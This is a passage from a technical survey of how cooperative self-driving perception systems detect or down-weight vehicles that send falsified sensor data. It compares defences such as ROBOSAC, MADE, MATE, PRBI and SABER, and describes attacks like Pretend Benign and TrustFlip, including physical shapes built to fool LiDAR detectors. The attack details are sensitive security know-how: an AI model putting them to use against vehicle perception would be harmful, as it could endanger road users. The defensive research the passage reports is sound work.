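\quad\Rightarrow\quad
N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\!\big[1-(1-\eta)^s\big]} \right\rceil
$$

With one attacker among five senders, η is 0.2. For groups of three, (1 − η)^s is 0.512, and reaching a 99% chance of success takes ln 0.01 / ln 0.488 = 6.4 tries, which rounds up to seven.

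The formula is approximate because it treats the senders in a group as independent draws from a very large pool. With exactly one attacker among five senders, the exact chance that a group of s senders contains no attacker is (5 − s)/5. The table compares the formula with this exact value and with the success rate that Li and colleagues measured.

| Group size | Tries by the formula | True chance that one group is clean | True chance of success in those tries | Measured |
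|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 80% | 99% | 96% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | 7 | 40% | 97% | 100% |
| 4 | 9 | 20% | 87% | 89% |

So the promised 99% does not hold for groups of four, the size that makes the most use of honest data. But there are only five such groups, so a receiver that never repeats a group would need at most five tries. Testing each sender separately would also take five. Random sampling is only worthwhile with many more senders than a junction is likely to have.

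Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on one scene from V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset in which several vehicles scan the same intersection. They used three attacks, PGD, BIM and C&W, which are general methods for calculating small changes that make a neural network fail. With one attacker among the five senders and no defence, average precision (AP, at an IoU threshold of 0.5 here and in the results that follow) was 0.40. The receiving vehicle alone reached 0.64. ROBOSAC, with groups of three and up to seven tries, reached 0.77, almost the same as the 0.78 possible with three honest senders.

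ROBOSAC also performed better than training on attacked examples when the attack changed. A network trained on PGD attacks scored 0.76 against PGD but 0.43 against C&W, while ROBOSAC scored 0.78 against PGD and 0.75 against C&W.

Each try took 27 ms on a fast graphics processor, after an initial 17 ms for the vehicle's own detections. That allows about seven tries per scan at V2X-Sim's five scans per second, but only three at ten scans per second. With three tries, ROBOSAC found a clean group of three in 77% of frames. If the same senders stay nearby, the receiver can reuse the result and skip most of this work.

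The receiver also needs the number of attackers. If that number is unknown, the receiver can start with all five senders and try smaller groups until one passes. This took about 8 tries in total with one attacker and 59 with four. The tries were spread over several frames, and the method assumes that the share of attackers stays the same.

The similarity threshold has to allow for differences caused by objects that the receiver can't see itself, and an attacker can exploit that allowance. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that an attack with subtle effects might go undetected, though they knew of none. *Pretend Benign*, by Lin and colleagues, later described such an attack.

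### Testing one sender, or half of them, at a time

Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *MADE*, avoid random sampling by checking every sender separately with two tests. The first compares the receiver's own boxes with the boxes it gets after fusing that one sender's map. It pairs each of the receiver's boxes with a fused box and adds up a penalty for each pair:

$$
\ell = \max(p-p',0) + \phi\,(1-\mathrm{IoU})
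$$

Here p is the detector's confidence in the original box, p′ is its confidence in the fused box, and φ (normally 1) sets the balance between the two terms. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the boxes have an IoU of 0.7, the penalty is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If the box disappears, the penalty is 1.9.

Only the receiver's own boxes count toward the penalty. A fake car in the half of the crossing hidden from the receiver matches none of those boxes, so it adds nothing to the penalty for cars. Removing a real car that only the senders can see also adds nothing.

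The second test can in principle detect such changes. It takes the difference between the feature maps with and without the sender and passes it through an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Zhao and colleagues train the autoencoder on differences caused by honest senders, so it should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly.

To set the alarm level, MADE compares each result with M results from honest senders:

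$$
\hat p = \frac{1+\text{number of honest results at least as large}}{1+M}
$$

If 20 of 1,000 honest results are at least as large as the sender's, a test gives 21/1,001, or 0.021. MADE excludes the sender if either test gives 0.025 or less, or if both give 0.05 or less. This rule is meant to keep false alarms near 5%.

The attack, which followed the method of Tu and colleagues, reduced average precision (AP) on V2X-Sim to 0.36 at medium strength. MADE raised AP to 0.58, compared with 0.60 for a defender who knows exactly which senders to exclude. MADE flagged about 95% of attackers at medium and high attack strength but 59% at the lowest, and it mistakenly flagged 6% to 8% of honest senders.

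On DAIR-V2X, recorded on real roads by a vehicle and a roadside unit, MADE reached an AP of 0.59 under attack, practically the same as perfect exclusion. This is less encouraging than it looks, because excluding the only sender leaves the vehicle on its own. With no attack, AP was 0.65 without MADE and 0.61 with it, compared with 0.59 for the vehicle alone, so MADE lost about four fifths of the benefit of cooperation. The reconstruction test seems to be responsible, since the box comparison alone gave an AP of 0.65 without an attack and 0.58 under one.

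MADE needs only honest data for training, whereas CP-Guard+ (2025) trains a classifier on feature maps from both honest and malicious senders, so its performance depends on which attacks are in the training data. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested CP-Guard+ on V2X-Sim, leaving one attack at a time out of the training data. CP-Guard+ reached an AP of 0.72 against PGD and 0.74 against C&W, well above the 0.44 of an undefended system under PGD. The newer method introduced in *CP-uniGuard* reached 0.80 against both.

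CP-uniGuard needs no attack data and no estimate of how many attackers there are. It splits the senders into two random halves, fuses each half's maps with the receiver's, and compares the resulting boxes with the receiver's own, using almost the same formula as MADE. The receiver accepts every sender in a half that agrees and keeps splitting any half that doesn't until it has isolated the attackers.

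With 64 senders and one attacker, this takes 12 tests, two at each of six levels, instead of the 64 needed to test each sender separately. But with five senders, Hu and colleagues measured an average of 4.8 tests for one attacker and exactly 8 for four, compared with five for separate testing.

CP-uniGuard adapts its threshold for agreement to recent scores, keeping one list from groups it accepted and another from groups it rejected. It takes a high value from the first list and a low value from the second, and gradually moves the threshold towards their midpoint. In tests, the threshold settled at around 0.4 from very different starting values. But the published proof that this method keeps errors below a chosen rate is invalid, because it treats the 95th percentile of the honest scores as the 5th.

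Under PGD attacks on V2X-Sim, CP-uniGuard's AP was 0.80, compared with 0.78 for ROBOSAC and 0.82 with five honest senders. ROBOSAC was set to stop at three senders, which probably explains much of CP-uniGuard's small lead. On DAIR-V2X, CP-uniGuard reached 0.58. The stated upper limit was 0.59, which is also the figure Zhao and colleagues give for perfectly excluding the roadside unit, so the receiving vehicle would have done about as well by ignoring that unit from the start.

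Hu and colleagues list three ways their method can fail. Attackers can agree on a false object in the receiver's blind spot. An attacker who knows the recent scores can stay just on the accepted side of the threshold. If the receiver's own sensors fail, the receiver may exclude the honest senders.

### Reducing a sender's weight

Excluding a sender discards all its data, including the accurate parts. LUCIA, the defence that Wang and colleagues published with their SOMBRA attack, keeps the sender's data but reduces its influence. It shrinks and normalises all the feature maps, measures how far each is from the others, and converts the distances into trust scores. The fusion network then multiplies its attention weights by these scores, so a sender with an unusual map has less influence on the result.

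The average distance between a vehicle's map and the others' helps identify attackers only while most vehicles are honest. Suppose four vehicles take part, any two honest maps differ by 1, and an attacker's map differs from an honest one by 3. With one attacker, the average distance is 1.67 for an honest vehicle and 3 for the attacker. With two attackers whose maps differ from each other by 1, the average is 2.33 for all four, so it no longer identifies the attackers. If the attackers' maps were more alike, the honest vehicles would have the higher average. One attacker with several identities could produce the same effect.

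*GLST* (2026) proposes a remedy that combines three trust scores:

- *Global trust* compares whole maps, much as LUCIA does. The receiver gets the smallest distance in the group, so the system can't mistake it for an outlier.
- *Local trust* looks only at cells where the receiver is unsure what is there but its map shows a strong response. It measures how far each sender's map is from a reference in those cells, at three levels of detail. The reference is the receiver's own map when there are at most three participants, and a trust-weighted average of all maps when there are more. The score combines the average difference with the 90th percentile, so that a large error in a few cells still counts.
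- *Structural trust* measures whether the pattern of high and low values in those cells resembles the receiver's.

The total for sender i, and its new attention weight, are

$$
t_i = 0.3\,t_i^{\text{global}} + 0.5\,t_i^{\text{local}} + 0.2\,t_i^{\text{struct}},
\qquad
\tilde w_i = \frac{t_i\,w_i}{\sum_j t_j\,w_j}
$$

Adding the scores instead of multiplying them means that one bad score can't silence an honest sender.

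The tests used OPV2V, the Where2comm fusion network and the *Pretend Benign* attack, with these results in AP:

| Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

Without an attack, AP was 0.91. LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but almost useless against two. With two attackers, its trust scores averaged 0.68 for honest participants and 0.62 for attackers, while GLST's averaged 0.32 and 0.02. If two honest vehicles and two attackers start with equal attention weights, the attackers end up with 48% of the total weight under LUCIA's scores and 7% under GLST's.

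ROBOSAC did better with two attackers than with one for no obvious reason, which suggests some caution about small differences in this table. Against PGD with four attackers, ROBOSAC and GLST both scored about 0.68, while LUCIA fell to zero.

The paper sometimes describes its attackers as coordinated, but each one calculated its false map independently. Attackers who planned together might do more damage. The results also don't include a score for the receiving vehicle working alone. This omission matters most with four attackers, because if the vehicle could reach 0.67 without any help, GLST's success there would consist of ignoring every sender.

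Two of the three scores can also penalise an honest sender for adding useful information. If the roadside unit detects a car where the receiver is unsure, its map differs from the receiver's in exactly the cells that GLST examines. The tests don't show how much useful information the receiver loses this way when there is no attack.

### Trust from what a sender should have seen

A better comparison would account for what each sender can see. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) does this with object lists. Each vehicle and roadside unit sends its position, the objects it is tracking and an estimate of the area its LiDAR can see. A central server combines the lists and works out which objects each participant should have reported.

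Suppose the waiting car reports a child on the hidden half of the crossing and the roadside unit reports nobody. The server treats this as evidence that the child isn't there, and so that the waiting car is unreliable, but only if the roadside unit has a clear view of that spot. A sender also loses trust if it fails to report an object in plain view.

The server turns each comparison into a *pseudomeasurement*, a trust value between 0 and 1 with a confidence attached. It uses these pseudomeasurements to update a separate probability distribution for the trustworthiness of each sender and each tracked object. In a simple update of this kind, a sender starts with one agreement and one contradiction, and its expected trust is the share of agreements. After eight more agreements and two more contradictions, its expected trust is 9/12, or 0.75. The distribution also shows how much evidence supports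 that number, which a single trust score does not. The server then gives less weight to distrusted senders and flags or removes distrusted objects.

MATE assumes that any participant may be dishonest, including the vehicle that will use the result. It also lets trust change over time, to account for a sender that starts lying after a period of honesty. But everyone has to trust the server. If two participants contradict each other and nobody else can see the area they disagree about, the outcome depends on their starting levels of trust.

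Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in CARLA with attacks that added, removed or moved objects along plausible paths. MATE identified compromised participants with nearly 90% accuracy and removed 94% of the error the attacks added to the combined picture, counting wrong positions and missing or extra objects.

### When the receiving vehicle may be compromised too

ROBOSAC, MADE, CP-uniGuard and GLST all use the receiver's own data as a reference. If someone is spoofing the receiver's LiDAR, these defences may exclude the senders that could expose the attack. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses data from the recent past as the reference. Its method, pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI), allows for the possibility that the receiver's feature map is false, as it does for the senders' maps.

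The idea is that a street changes little between two scans. PRBI matches the boxes in the current frame, D_t, with those in the last frame it accepted, D_ref, and calculates

$$
J = \frac{|M|}{|D_t|+|D_{\text{ref}}|-|M|}
$$

where |M| is the number of matched pairs. If each frame has 20 boxes and 18 match, J is 18/22, or 0.82. In the tests, J was around 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 with one. PRBI treats anything below 0.35 as a sign of attack and then searches for the attackers:

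1. It divides all n vehicles, including the receiver, into two groups. The m most suspicious vehicles (with m rounded down) go into one and the rest into the other.
2. It fuses each group separately and compares the result with the last accepted frame. Every vehicle in a group that passes gets a point.
3. It estimates the number of attackers again, from the points β of all vehicles after N rounds:

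$$
\eta = \frac{\sum_i \beta_i}{nN}, \qquad m = \log_2\frac{1}{\eta}
$$

4. It updates each vehicle's probability of being honest with Bayes' rule. The prior gives a weight of 0.65 to the vehicle's share of passed rounds and 0.35 to its previous probability.
5. It repeats this until m is stable and equals the number of vehicles with zero probability of being honest. It excludes those vehicles.

The formula for m comes from random grouping. If each vehicle has an even chance of being in a group, all k attackers are absent with probability 2^(−k), so a pass rate of one quarter suggests two attackers. PRBI's groups soon stop being random, but the estimate corrects itself. If m is too low, some attackers end up in the larger group, neither group passes, and m rises. Once m is high enough, the larger group contains no attackers, its members gain points, and m falls. An attacker whose data spoils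 every group it joins never gets a point, so its probability stays at zero.

If both groups fail at the start, PRBI keeps splitting them until a subset passes, then uses that subset for the current frame.

Yu and colleagues tested PRBI on five V2X-Sim scenes of 100 frames each. With two attackers among five vehicles and the V2VNet fusion network, average precision was 0.81 without an attack and 0.17 under a PGD attack. PRBI raised it to 0.69, compared with 0.56 for a single vehicle working alone. According to the paper's tables, PRBI recovers between 79.4% and 86.9% of the precision lost to the attack, although the abstract gives these figures as percentages of the precision before the attack.

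PRBI found every attacker, even when four of the five vehicles were attackers or when they attacked only every fifth frame. It wrongly excluded honest vehicles only when there were two attackers, at a rate of about 6%. It usually took two to four frames to identify the attackers and needed 2.5 group tests per frame on average, while ROBOSAC and CP-uniGuard's splitting procedure each needed about 7.

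Identification slows as the group grows, taking about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At V2X-Sim's five frames a second, that is 20 and up to 100 seconds, by which time most of the cars would have left the junction. Keeping the number of tests per frame constant saves little when the number of frames rises so steeply. PRBI also stops testing once it has identified the attackers, so a vehicle that starts attacking later would go unnoticed.

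The claim that PRBI needs no trusted vehicle also depends on the first frame being correct. If someone is already spoofing the receiver's LiDAR when the senders come into range, the false object becomes part of the reference. If that object stays steady, PRBI accepts it because it looks the same from frame to frame. Yu and colleagues did not test this case, since they changed the feature maps of compromised vehicles directly and did not simulate LiDAR spoofing.

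### A lie about a single object

These defences can miss large changes, as PRBI's threshold shows. In the example with 20 boxes per frame and 18 matches, an attacker could add 29 false boxes without pushing J below 0.35. If all 20 boxes would otherwise match, an attacker could remove 13 of them. Yu and colleagues argue that an attack too weak to lower J has not affected perception much. This is true of average precision, but one false detection of a child on the crossing is enough to stop the turning car, and failing to detect a real child there is enough to cause a collision.

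Trust based on many objects has a similar weakness. Suppose the waiting car reports 20 objects in every frame, 19 real and one false, and other participants can check them all. Under the simple counting rule, its trust after ten frames is 191/202, or about 0.95. An honest car whose detector is wrong about one object in twenty gets the same score. Liu and colleagues observed this effect in MATE, where a sender's trust rises with the number of objects that others confirm.

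*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* tested three of the defences against senders who lied about one to three objects. These are the results for PGD attacks lasting five frames. AUC is the area under the curve of true positives against false positives, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| Defence | Attackers flagged, 1 / 3 false objects | Honest senders flagged, 1 / 3 false objects | AUC, 1 / 3 false objects |
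|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 1.1% / 1.2% | 1.1% / 1.1% | – |
| LUCIA | 24.5% / 25.4% | 28.0% / 27.9% | 0.47 / 0.47 |
| MATE | 25.7% / 28.5% | 22.6% / 25.3% | 0.52 / 0.54 |

All three were close to guessing. The paper proposes a rival method, and its choice of thresholds could put the others at a disadvantage, but AUC does not depend on a threshold. PosePert, which shifts a real car by half a metre, is even harder to detect this way. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* reports that ROBOSAC and MATE caught at most 5% of those attacks.

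A high trust score is therefore weak evidence for any particular report. It can indicate that a sender isn't corrupting the whole scene, but the receiving vehicle still has to check individual objects, such as a child on the crossing, separately. MATE at least keeps a trust estimate for each object, which can fall while the sender's score stays high.

### Attackers who knew the defence

Most of the good results above come from tests against attackers who knew the perception network but ignored the defence. Papers call such attacks "white-box", which can suggest that the attacker knew everything. The attacks on ROBOSAC in its original tests, and those on CP-uniGuard and PRBI, were designed only to cause as many detection errors as possible, which makes them easy to notice. In the *GLST* tests, one PGD attacker caused about 30 false boxes per frame and one BIM attacker over 300, compared with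 fewer than 3 for *Pretend Benign*.

Zhao and colleagues also tested MADE against two or three attackers working together. Because MADE checks senders separately, the attackers split the work so that each did less damage on its own. When all three senders were dishonest, AP was 0.44 with MADE and 0.50 for the vehicle alone, so the receiver did worse cooperating under MADE than it did alone. Even these attackers did not try to keep MADE's two test results low.

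*Pretend Benign* was designed to evade defences that check for agreement, and ROBOSAC's 0.49 against it is the clearest result for this kind of attacker. GLST did well against the same attack, but nobody had adapted the attack to GLST's three scores. TrustFlip, Liu and colleagues' attack that makes an honest sender look dishonest, does exploit how LUCIA and MATE calculate trust. The MVIG attack, from *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, also adapts to defences, but its largest reported effect was on CAD.

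*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* presents the newest proposal, a defence called STTrust that adds each identity's past behaviour to the evidence and combines it with consistency over time. STTrust improved detection both when the attacker knew the victim's network and when the attacker had to use a substitute. Neither condition means that the attacker knew about STTrust.

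The defences also require different conditions to work. Those that compare senders with the receiver don't need an honest majority, because the receiver can always fall back on its own view. The term "identical models" includes different networks that produce compatible feature maps.

| Defence | Trusted receiver | Honest majority | Known number of attackers | Identical models | Training on known attacks |
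|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | Yes | No | Yes, or extra tries to estimate it | Yes | No |
| MADE | Yes | No | No | Yes | No, honest data only |
| CP-Guard+ | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| CP-uniGuard | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| LUCIA | Not as the only reference | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MATE | No, but a trusted server | Yes, unless some senders start with more trust | No | No | No |
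| PRBI | No, but a correct first frame | No | No | Yes | No |
| GLST | Yes | Not in the tests | No | Yes | No |

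## Deciding who is wrong when sources disagree

Suppose the turning car's LiDAR shows a child on the half of the crossing that the van doesn't hide, but the waiting car reports the same spot as visible and empty. Either somebody is faking a child in the turning car's scan, or the waiting car is helping to hide a real one. Two of the defences described above give opposite answers. They come from separate research groups, though both first authors are called Zhang.

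The scan comparison that Zhang and colleagues built to counter LiDAR spoofing identifies the turning car's own sensor as the source of the error and rejects the child as a false detection. CAD, which Zhang and colleagues built to counter data fabrication, keeps her on the map.

| On ground that both vehicles can see | Scan comparison | CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Own sensors show an object, neighbour reports empty ground | Phantom, so the vehicle ignores it | The object stays on the map |
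| Own sensors show empty ground, neighbour reports an object | No unsafe region, unless the vehicle's own scan has unexplained points there | The ground stays free, and a detected box there counts as an inserted object |

The scan comparison assumes an honest neighbour and at most one attack, while CAD's threat model excludes LiDAR and GPS spoofing. Each rule fails against the attack the other is meant to handle. The scan comparison would delete a real child if a dishonest neighbour left her out of its data, and CAD would keep a phantom object created by a laser even when an honest neighbour sees a clear road. The first mistake is much worse, but the second makes the neighbour's data useless against attacks on the vehicle's own sensors. Outside data can expose such attacks only if it is sometimes allowed to overrule those sensors.

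CAD's exception for sensors that a separate detector has flagged doesn't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest existing detectors such as CARLO and LIFE, which are on-board checks, so outside data can override the vehicle's sensors only after the vehicle has detected the attack on its own. If the on-board checks fail, as they might against matching fakes in the camera and the LiDAR, CAD still favors the vehicle's fake sensor data over the outside data.

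Hallyburton and Pajic make the same objection to older misbehaviour detectors for vehicle networks, arguing that a vehicle's absolute trust in its own data is justified only if the attacker is in the network and not on any vehicle. Most existing defences assume that the receiving vehicle is trustworthy. Yu and colleagues write that all of them do, but MATE is an exception.

### Two sources reveal a conflict but not its cause

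Now take the opposite conflict, in which the waiting car reports a child on ground that looks empty to the turning car. Let m be the probability that the turning car's sensors miss a child who is there, and f the probability that the waiting car reports a child who isn't. If both cars are otherwise nearly always right, Bayes' rule gives

$$
\frac{P(\text{child}\mid\text{conflict})}{P(\text{no child}\mid\text{conflict})}
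\approx
\frac{P(\text{child})}{P(\text{no child})}\times\frac{m}{f}
$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that before either car took a reading, a child was as likely to be present as absent, so the first fraction is 1. If m is 1 in 1,000 and f is 1 in 10,000, the odds are 10 to 1 that the waiting car is right. The turning car should then act on the waiting car's report rather than its own sensor data.

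But suppose an attacker has picked this junction, and the probability of fabrication here is 1 in 100. Then the odds are 10 to 1 that there is no child. The figure of 1 in 10,000 may still be correct as an average over all driving, but it doesn't apply here because attackers don't spread their false reports evenly over the road network. Likewise, if somebody might be aiming a spoofer at the turning car, m could also be 1 in 100, and then the odds are even.

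The assumption about the child matters as much as the error rates. If a child stands on that patch of ground at one moment in a hundred, the first fraction is 1/99, and the original 10 to 1 in favour of the waiting car becomes roughly 10 to 1 against. (An 9% chance of a child is still a very good reason not to drive over the spot, so the more likely explanation doesn't settle what the car should do.)

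Waiting for more messages may not help, even though the waiting car sends up to ten a second, because the frames aren't independent evidence. Three independent frames with a ratio of 10 each would give odds of 1,000 to 1, but a dishonest sender can repeat its false report in every message, and an object that fools a LiDAR in one frame will probably fool it in the next.

Repetition helps rule out ordinary mistakes. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* measured the errors of single vehicles in OPV2V and found that most wrong boxes were more than 50 metres away and that most runs of errors were short. A conflict about a nearby object that lasts for a second is therefore more suspicious than a brief one about a distant object, but both cars remain equally suspect.

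### What a third source adds

Hallyburton and Pajic write that if only some of the participants who should see an object report it, either those who report it have a false detection or the others have missed it. A third source can make one of these explanations much less likely than the other.

The arithmetic is easier in powers of ten, still starting from even odds. A report of a child counts +4 if the sender would fabricate it 1 time in 10,000, and +2 if the sender would fabricate it 1 time in 100. A view of empty ground counts −3 if the source misses 1 child in 1,000. The scores can be added if the sources' errors are independent. The turning car sees empty ground in every row, so each sum includes its −3.

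| Reports from outside | Sum | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting car reports a child, fabrication 1 in 10,000 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 10 to 1 for a child |
| Waiting car reports a child, fabrication 1 in 100 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 10 to 1 against |
| As above, and the roadside unit (1 in 10,000) also reports her | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 1,000 to 1 for |
| Waiting car (1 in 100) reports her, roadside unit sees empty ground | 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 | 10,000 to 1 against |
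| Two independent cars (1 in 100 each) report her | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 10 to 1 for |
| The same two cars, with one attacker controlling both | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 10 to 1 against |

A simple majority vote gets the last row wrong. It treats the last two rows the same, as two reports against one, but in the last row an attacker controls both cars and will make them agree, so the second report adds nothing. A vote also ignores that a report from a well-protected roadside unit may deserve more weight than one from an unknown car. It fails badly if it counts sources that can't see the spot. Three cars parked behind the van have no information about the hidden half of the crossing, so their lack of a report shouldn't count against the one car that can see it.

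Zhang and colleagues accept this limit for CAD. They write that majority voting could point to the likely attacker but works poorly where honest vehicles aren't the majority.

Starting with unequal trust can reduce the number of honest sources a system needs. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest deploying a few highly trusted participants to outweigh unknown ones, and giving newcomers an uncertain starting score so that they have little influence at first. They left a full study of these starting values to later work. In one of their case studies, false objects that wandered at random affected two of the four participants. MATE still identified both affected participants and removed 76% of the added error on average. However, Hallyburton and Pajic warn that attackers who coordinate could confirm each other's false objects, and that a lone participant's report can't be verified.

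The newest trust method, SABER (October 2026), comes from *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*. It addresses the problem that a sender can offset one false object with many true ones. SABER keeps a separate record for each pair of sender and object, and looks for senders that repeatedly omit a nearby object they should see or repeatedly report one that others don't. It then compares such a sender with everybody else. Let q be the trust, based only on the other participants, that the object exists, and let d be 1 if the sender reports it and 0 if it doesn't. The sender's consistency v and the weight w of this evidence are

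$$
v = d\,q + (1-d)(1-q), \qquad w = \lambda\,|2q-1|
$$

where λ is at least 1 and sets how strongly the evidence counts. If the others are 90% sure that a child is there, a sender that omits her gets a consistency of 0.1 and the evidence has a weight of 0.8λ. If they are undecided, at 50%, the weight is zero and nobody loses trust. The sender's worst score on any such object then limits its overall trust.

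In tests with object lists, one attacker and one false object lasting ten frames, SABER flagged every attacker that inserted an object and 5.6% of honest senders, while MATE flagged 11% of these attackers and 10% of honest senders. When attackers removed an object, SABER flagged 90% of them and 3.5% of honest senders, while MATE flagged 97% and 15%.

The sender's own reports must be left out of q. When the researchers included them at the same threshold, detection of inserted objects fell to zero. But leaving them out only stops a sender from confirming its own reports. The researchers acknowledge that with a single honest observer, two senders of similar standing can still contradict each other without a resolution. The tests mostly avoided this situation because they used three to five participants, only one of them dishonest. SABER also relies on the receiving vehicle as a trusted place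 to combine the data, so it doesn't settle what happens if that vehicle's own sensors are attacked.

### TrustFlip: making an honest car look dishonest

All of this assumes that honest sources with a clear view agree, apart from ordinary errors. TrustFlip, the attack that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, breaks this assumption with a physical object that one honest car misses and the others detect. Nobody sends a false message, and the targeted car reports what its sensors show, but the defence flags its disagreement with the other sources, and the car loses trust or drops out of the fused result.

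At the junction, the car in front of the waiting car could carry such an object. The roadside unit, which views that car from the side, would report it, while the waiting car, directly behind, would report nothing there. Within a second or so, the turning car would lower its trust in the waiting car considerably. If a child then steps onto the hidden half of the crossing while a bus blocks the roadside unit's view, only the waiting car can detect her, and the turning car will give its report less weight.

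The attacker doesn't need access to any vehicle, spoofing equipment or a V2X radio. But designing the object requires detailed knowledge of the detector and, in the strongest version of the attack, of the defence and its thresholds. To use the object on the road, the attacker only has to know the layout and roughly where the other cars are.

The hard part is that different cars often see some of the same surfaces, so reshaping a surface to hide the object from one car can hide it from the others too. When Liu and colleagues optimised a plain box for both goals at once, the targeted car missed it 73% of the time, but the others detected it only 37% of the time. They therefore started from three shapes that already look different from different sides:

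- a car with a *reshaped rear*, whose front and sides still look like a car
- an ordinary car with a *rear panel* mounted behind it
- a *hollow* structure made of two upright boards, which laser pulses from behind pass between, and which looks like the side of a car from the side

The hollow structure is the easiest of the three for a person to notice, and the only one that works against CAD. The attack needs the targeted car's map to show free ground where the other cars' maps show an object, but the map still shows something behind a solid car, however oddly shaped.

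Liu and colleagues tested the attack against four defences (CAD, MATE, MADE and LUCIA) on 430 short scenarios from OPV2V and on real recordings from V2X-Real. They inserted simulated laser returns from the objects into the V2X-Real recordings. The table gives the share of cases in which the defence's result counted against the targeted car. A case is a ten-frame scenario for MATE and a single frame for the others. For CAD, a conflict in the map comparison at the object's location was enough.

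| Defence, detector or fusion network, data | No attack | Reshaped rear | Rear panel | Hollow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, PointPillars, OPV2V | 12.9% | 87.8% | 34.0% | 66.7% |
| MATE, PIXOR, OPV2V | 19.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| CAD, PointPillars, OPV2V | – | – | – | 50.8% |
| MADE, AttFusion, OPV2V | 9.9% | 52.1% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| LUCIA, AttFusion, OPV2V | 31.7% | 32.9% | 27.1% | 39.1% |
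| LUCIA, Where2comm, OPV2V | 36.6% | 37.0% | 34.7% | 57.5% |
| MATE, PointPillars, V2X-Real | 27.8% | 55.2% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| MADE, AttFusion, V2X-Real | 9.3% | 44.4% | 19.5% | 24.5% |

The first row shows the headline figure, suppression in up to 87.76% of scenarios. The effect is still large after subtracting the 12.9% of scenarios in which MATE distrusts that car without any attack. This difference is much smaller on real recordings, partly because noisy tracking interrupts the run of disagreements that MATE needs.

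The other headline figure, a loss of up to 6.0 percentage points of average precision, comes from a different case, LUCIA with AttFusion and the reshaped car. In that case, LUCIA suppressed the targeted car hardly more often than it did without an attack, so lost trust can't explain most of the loss. Presumably most of it occurs because the reshaped car is harder to detect than an ordinary one. In the MATE case with 87.76% suppression, the loss was 4.2 points.

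A separate measurement by Liu and colleagues gives a clearer idea of how much harm trust poisoning alone could do. When they left the targeted car out of every frame in scenes without an attack, average precision fell by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the network. An attacker can also wait for a good opportunity. In 50 scenarios chosen to favour the attack, suppression reached 91%, and in another 50 where the targeted car's view was especially valuable, the loss in average precision reached 13 points.

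To test the shapes outside simulation, Liu and colleagues hand-built full-size versions of the hollow structure and the rear panel, using the shapes from before optimisation. They scanned them with a Velodyne LiDAR on a closed road, with everything stationary. For both objects, PointPillars detected a vehicle from the side but not from behind. Scans of the optimised shapes, 3D-printed at 1:35 scale, showed the expected pattern of laser returns. The basic effect is therefore real, but the reshaped car behind the 87.76% figure has never been built at full size, and the physical tests didn't include moving traffic or a trust defence.

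### Why the resistant defences are no better

LUCIA looks fairly robust in the table. Liu and colleagues tested ROBOSAC separately and found that it rarely excluded the targeted car at any threshold they tried. One might conclude that these are the defences to use.

ROBOSAC and LUCIA resist TrustFlip for the same reason that they miss most false reports about a single object. ROBOSAC compares whole sets of boxes and LUCIA averages over parts of the feature map, so one disputed car barely changes the result. Even when the researchers deleted the object from the targeted car's scan, LUCIA rated the car only moderately more suspicious. Liu and colleagues call this the *sensitivity-attribution dilemma*: a defence that detects a disagreement about one object can be made to blame the wrong car, while one that doesn't detect it gives little protection against a fabricated child.

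SABER is relatively sensitive because it looks for the pattern TrustFlip produces, in which a sender keeps omitting a nearby object that everyone else reports. The same four researchers wrote both papers, but the attacks they used to test SABER don't include TrustFlip. SABER is unlikely to do well against it, because a car that can't see an object and a car that is hiding one send the same message.

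### TrustReflect: letting a car doubt its own view

In principle, the targeted car can detect the difference itself. Liu and colleagues propose a countermeasure called TrustReflect, in which every vehicle runs the defence's test on its own data. If a vehicle's data on some area keeps looking suspicious (for two consecutive frames in the experiments), the vehicle attaches a mask to its messages that marks the area as uncertain. Receivers then leave out its data on that area when they calculate trust and fuse data. The other vehicles would therefore disregard the waiting car's view of the car in front, but its report of the child would keep its weight.

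This requires one extra field in the V2X message and no retraining. In the tests, it cut the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%, relative to the rate without it. The table shows some of the strongest attacks.

| Defence, object, data | Without TrustReflect | With TrustReflect | With TrustReflect, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, reshaped rear, OPV2V | 87.8% | 28.6% | 9.5% |
| CAD, hollow, OPV2V | 50.8% | 0.5% | – |
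| MADE, reshaped rear, OPV2V | 52.1% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| LUCIA, hollow, OPV2V | 57.5% | 10.3% | 10.9% |
| MATE, reshaped rear, V2X-Real | 55.2% | 24.6% | 16.7% |

This nearly solves the problem for CAD, MADE and LUCIA. On OPV2V, however, MATE still judged the targeted car to be wrong three times as often as it did without an attack, and average precision recovered only 0.9 of the 4.2 points it had lost.

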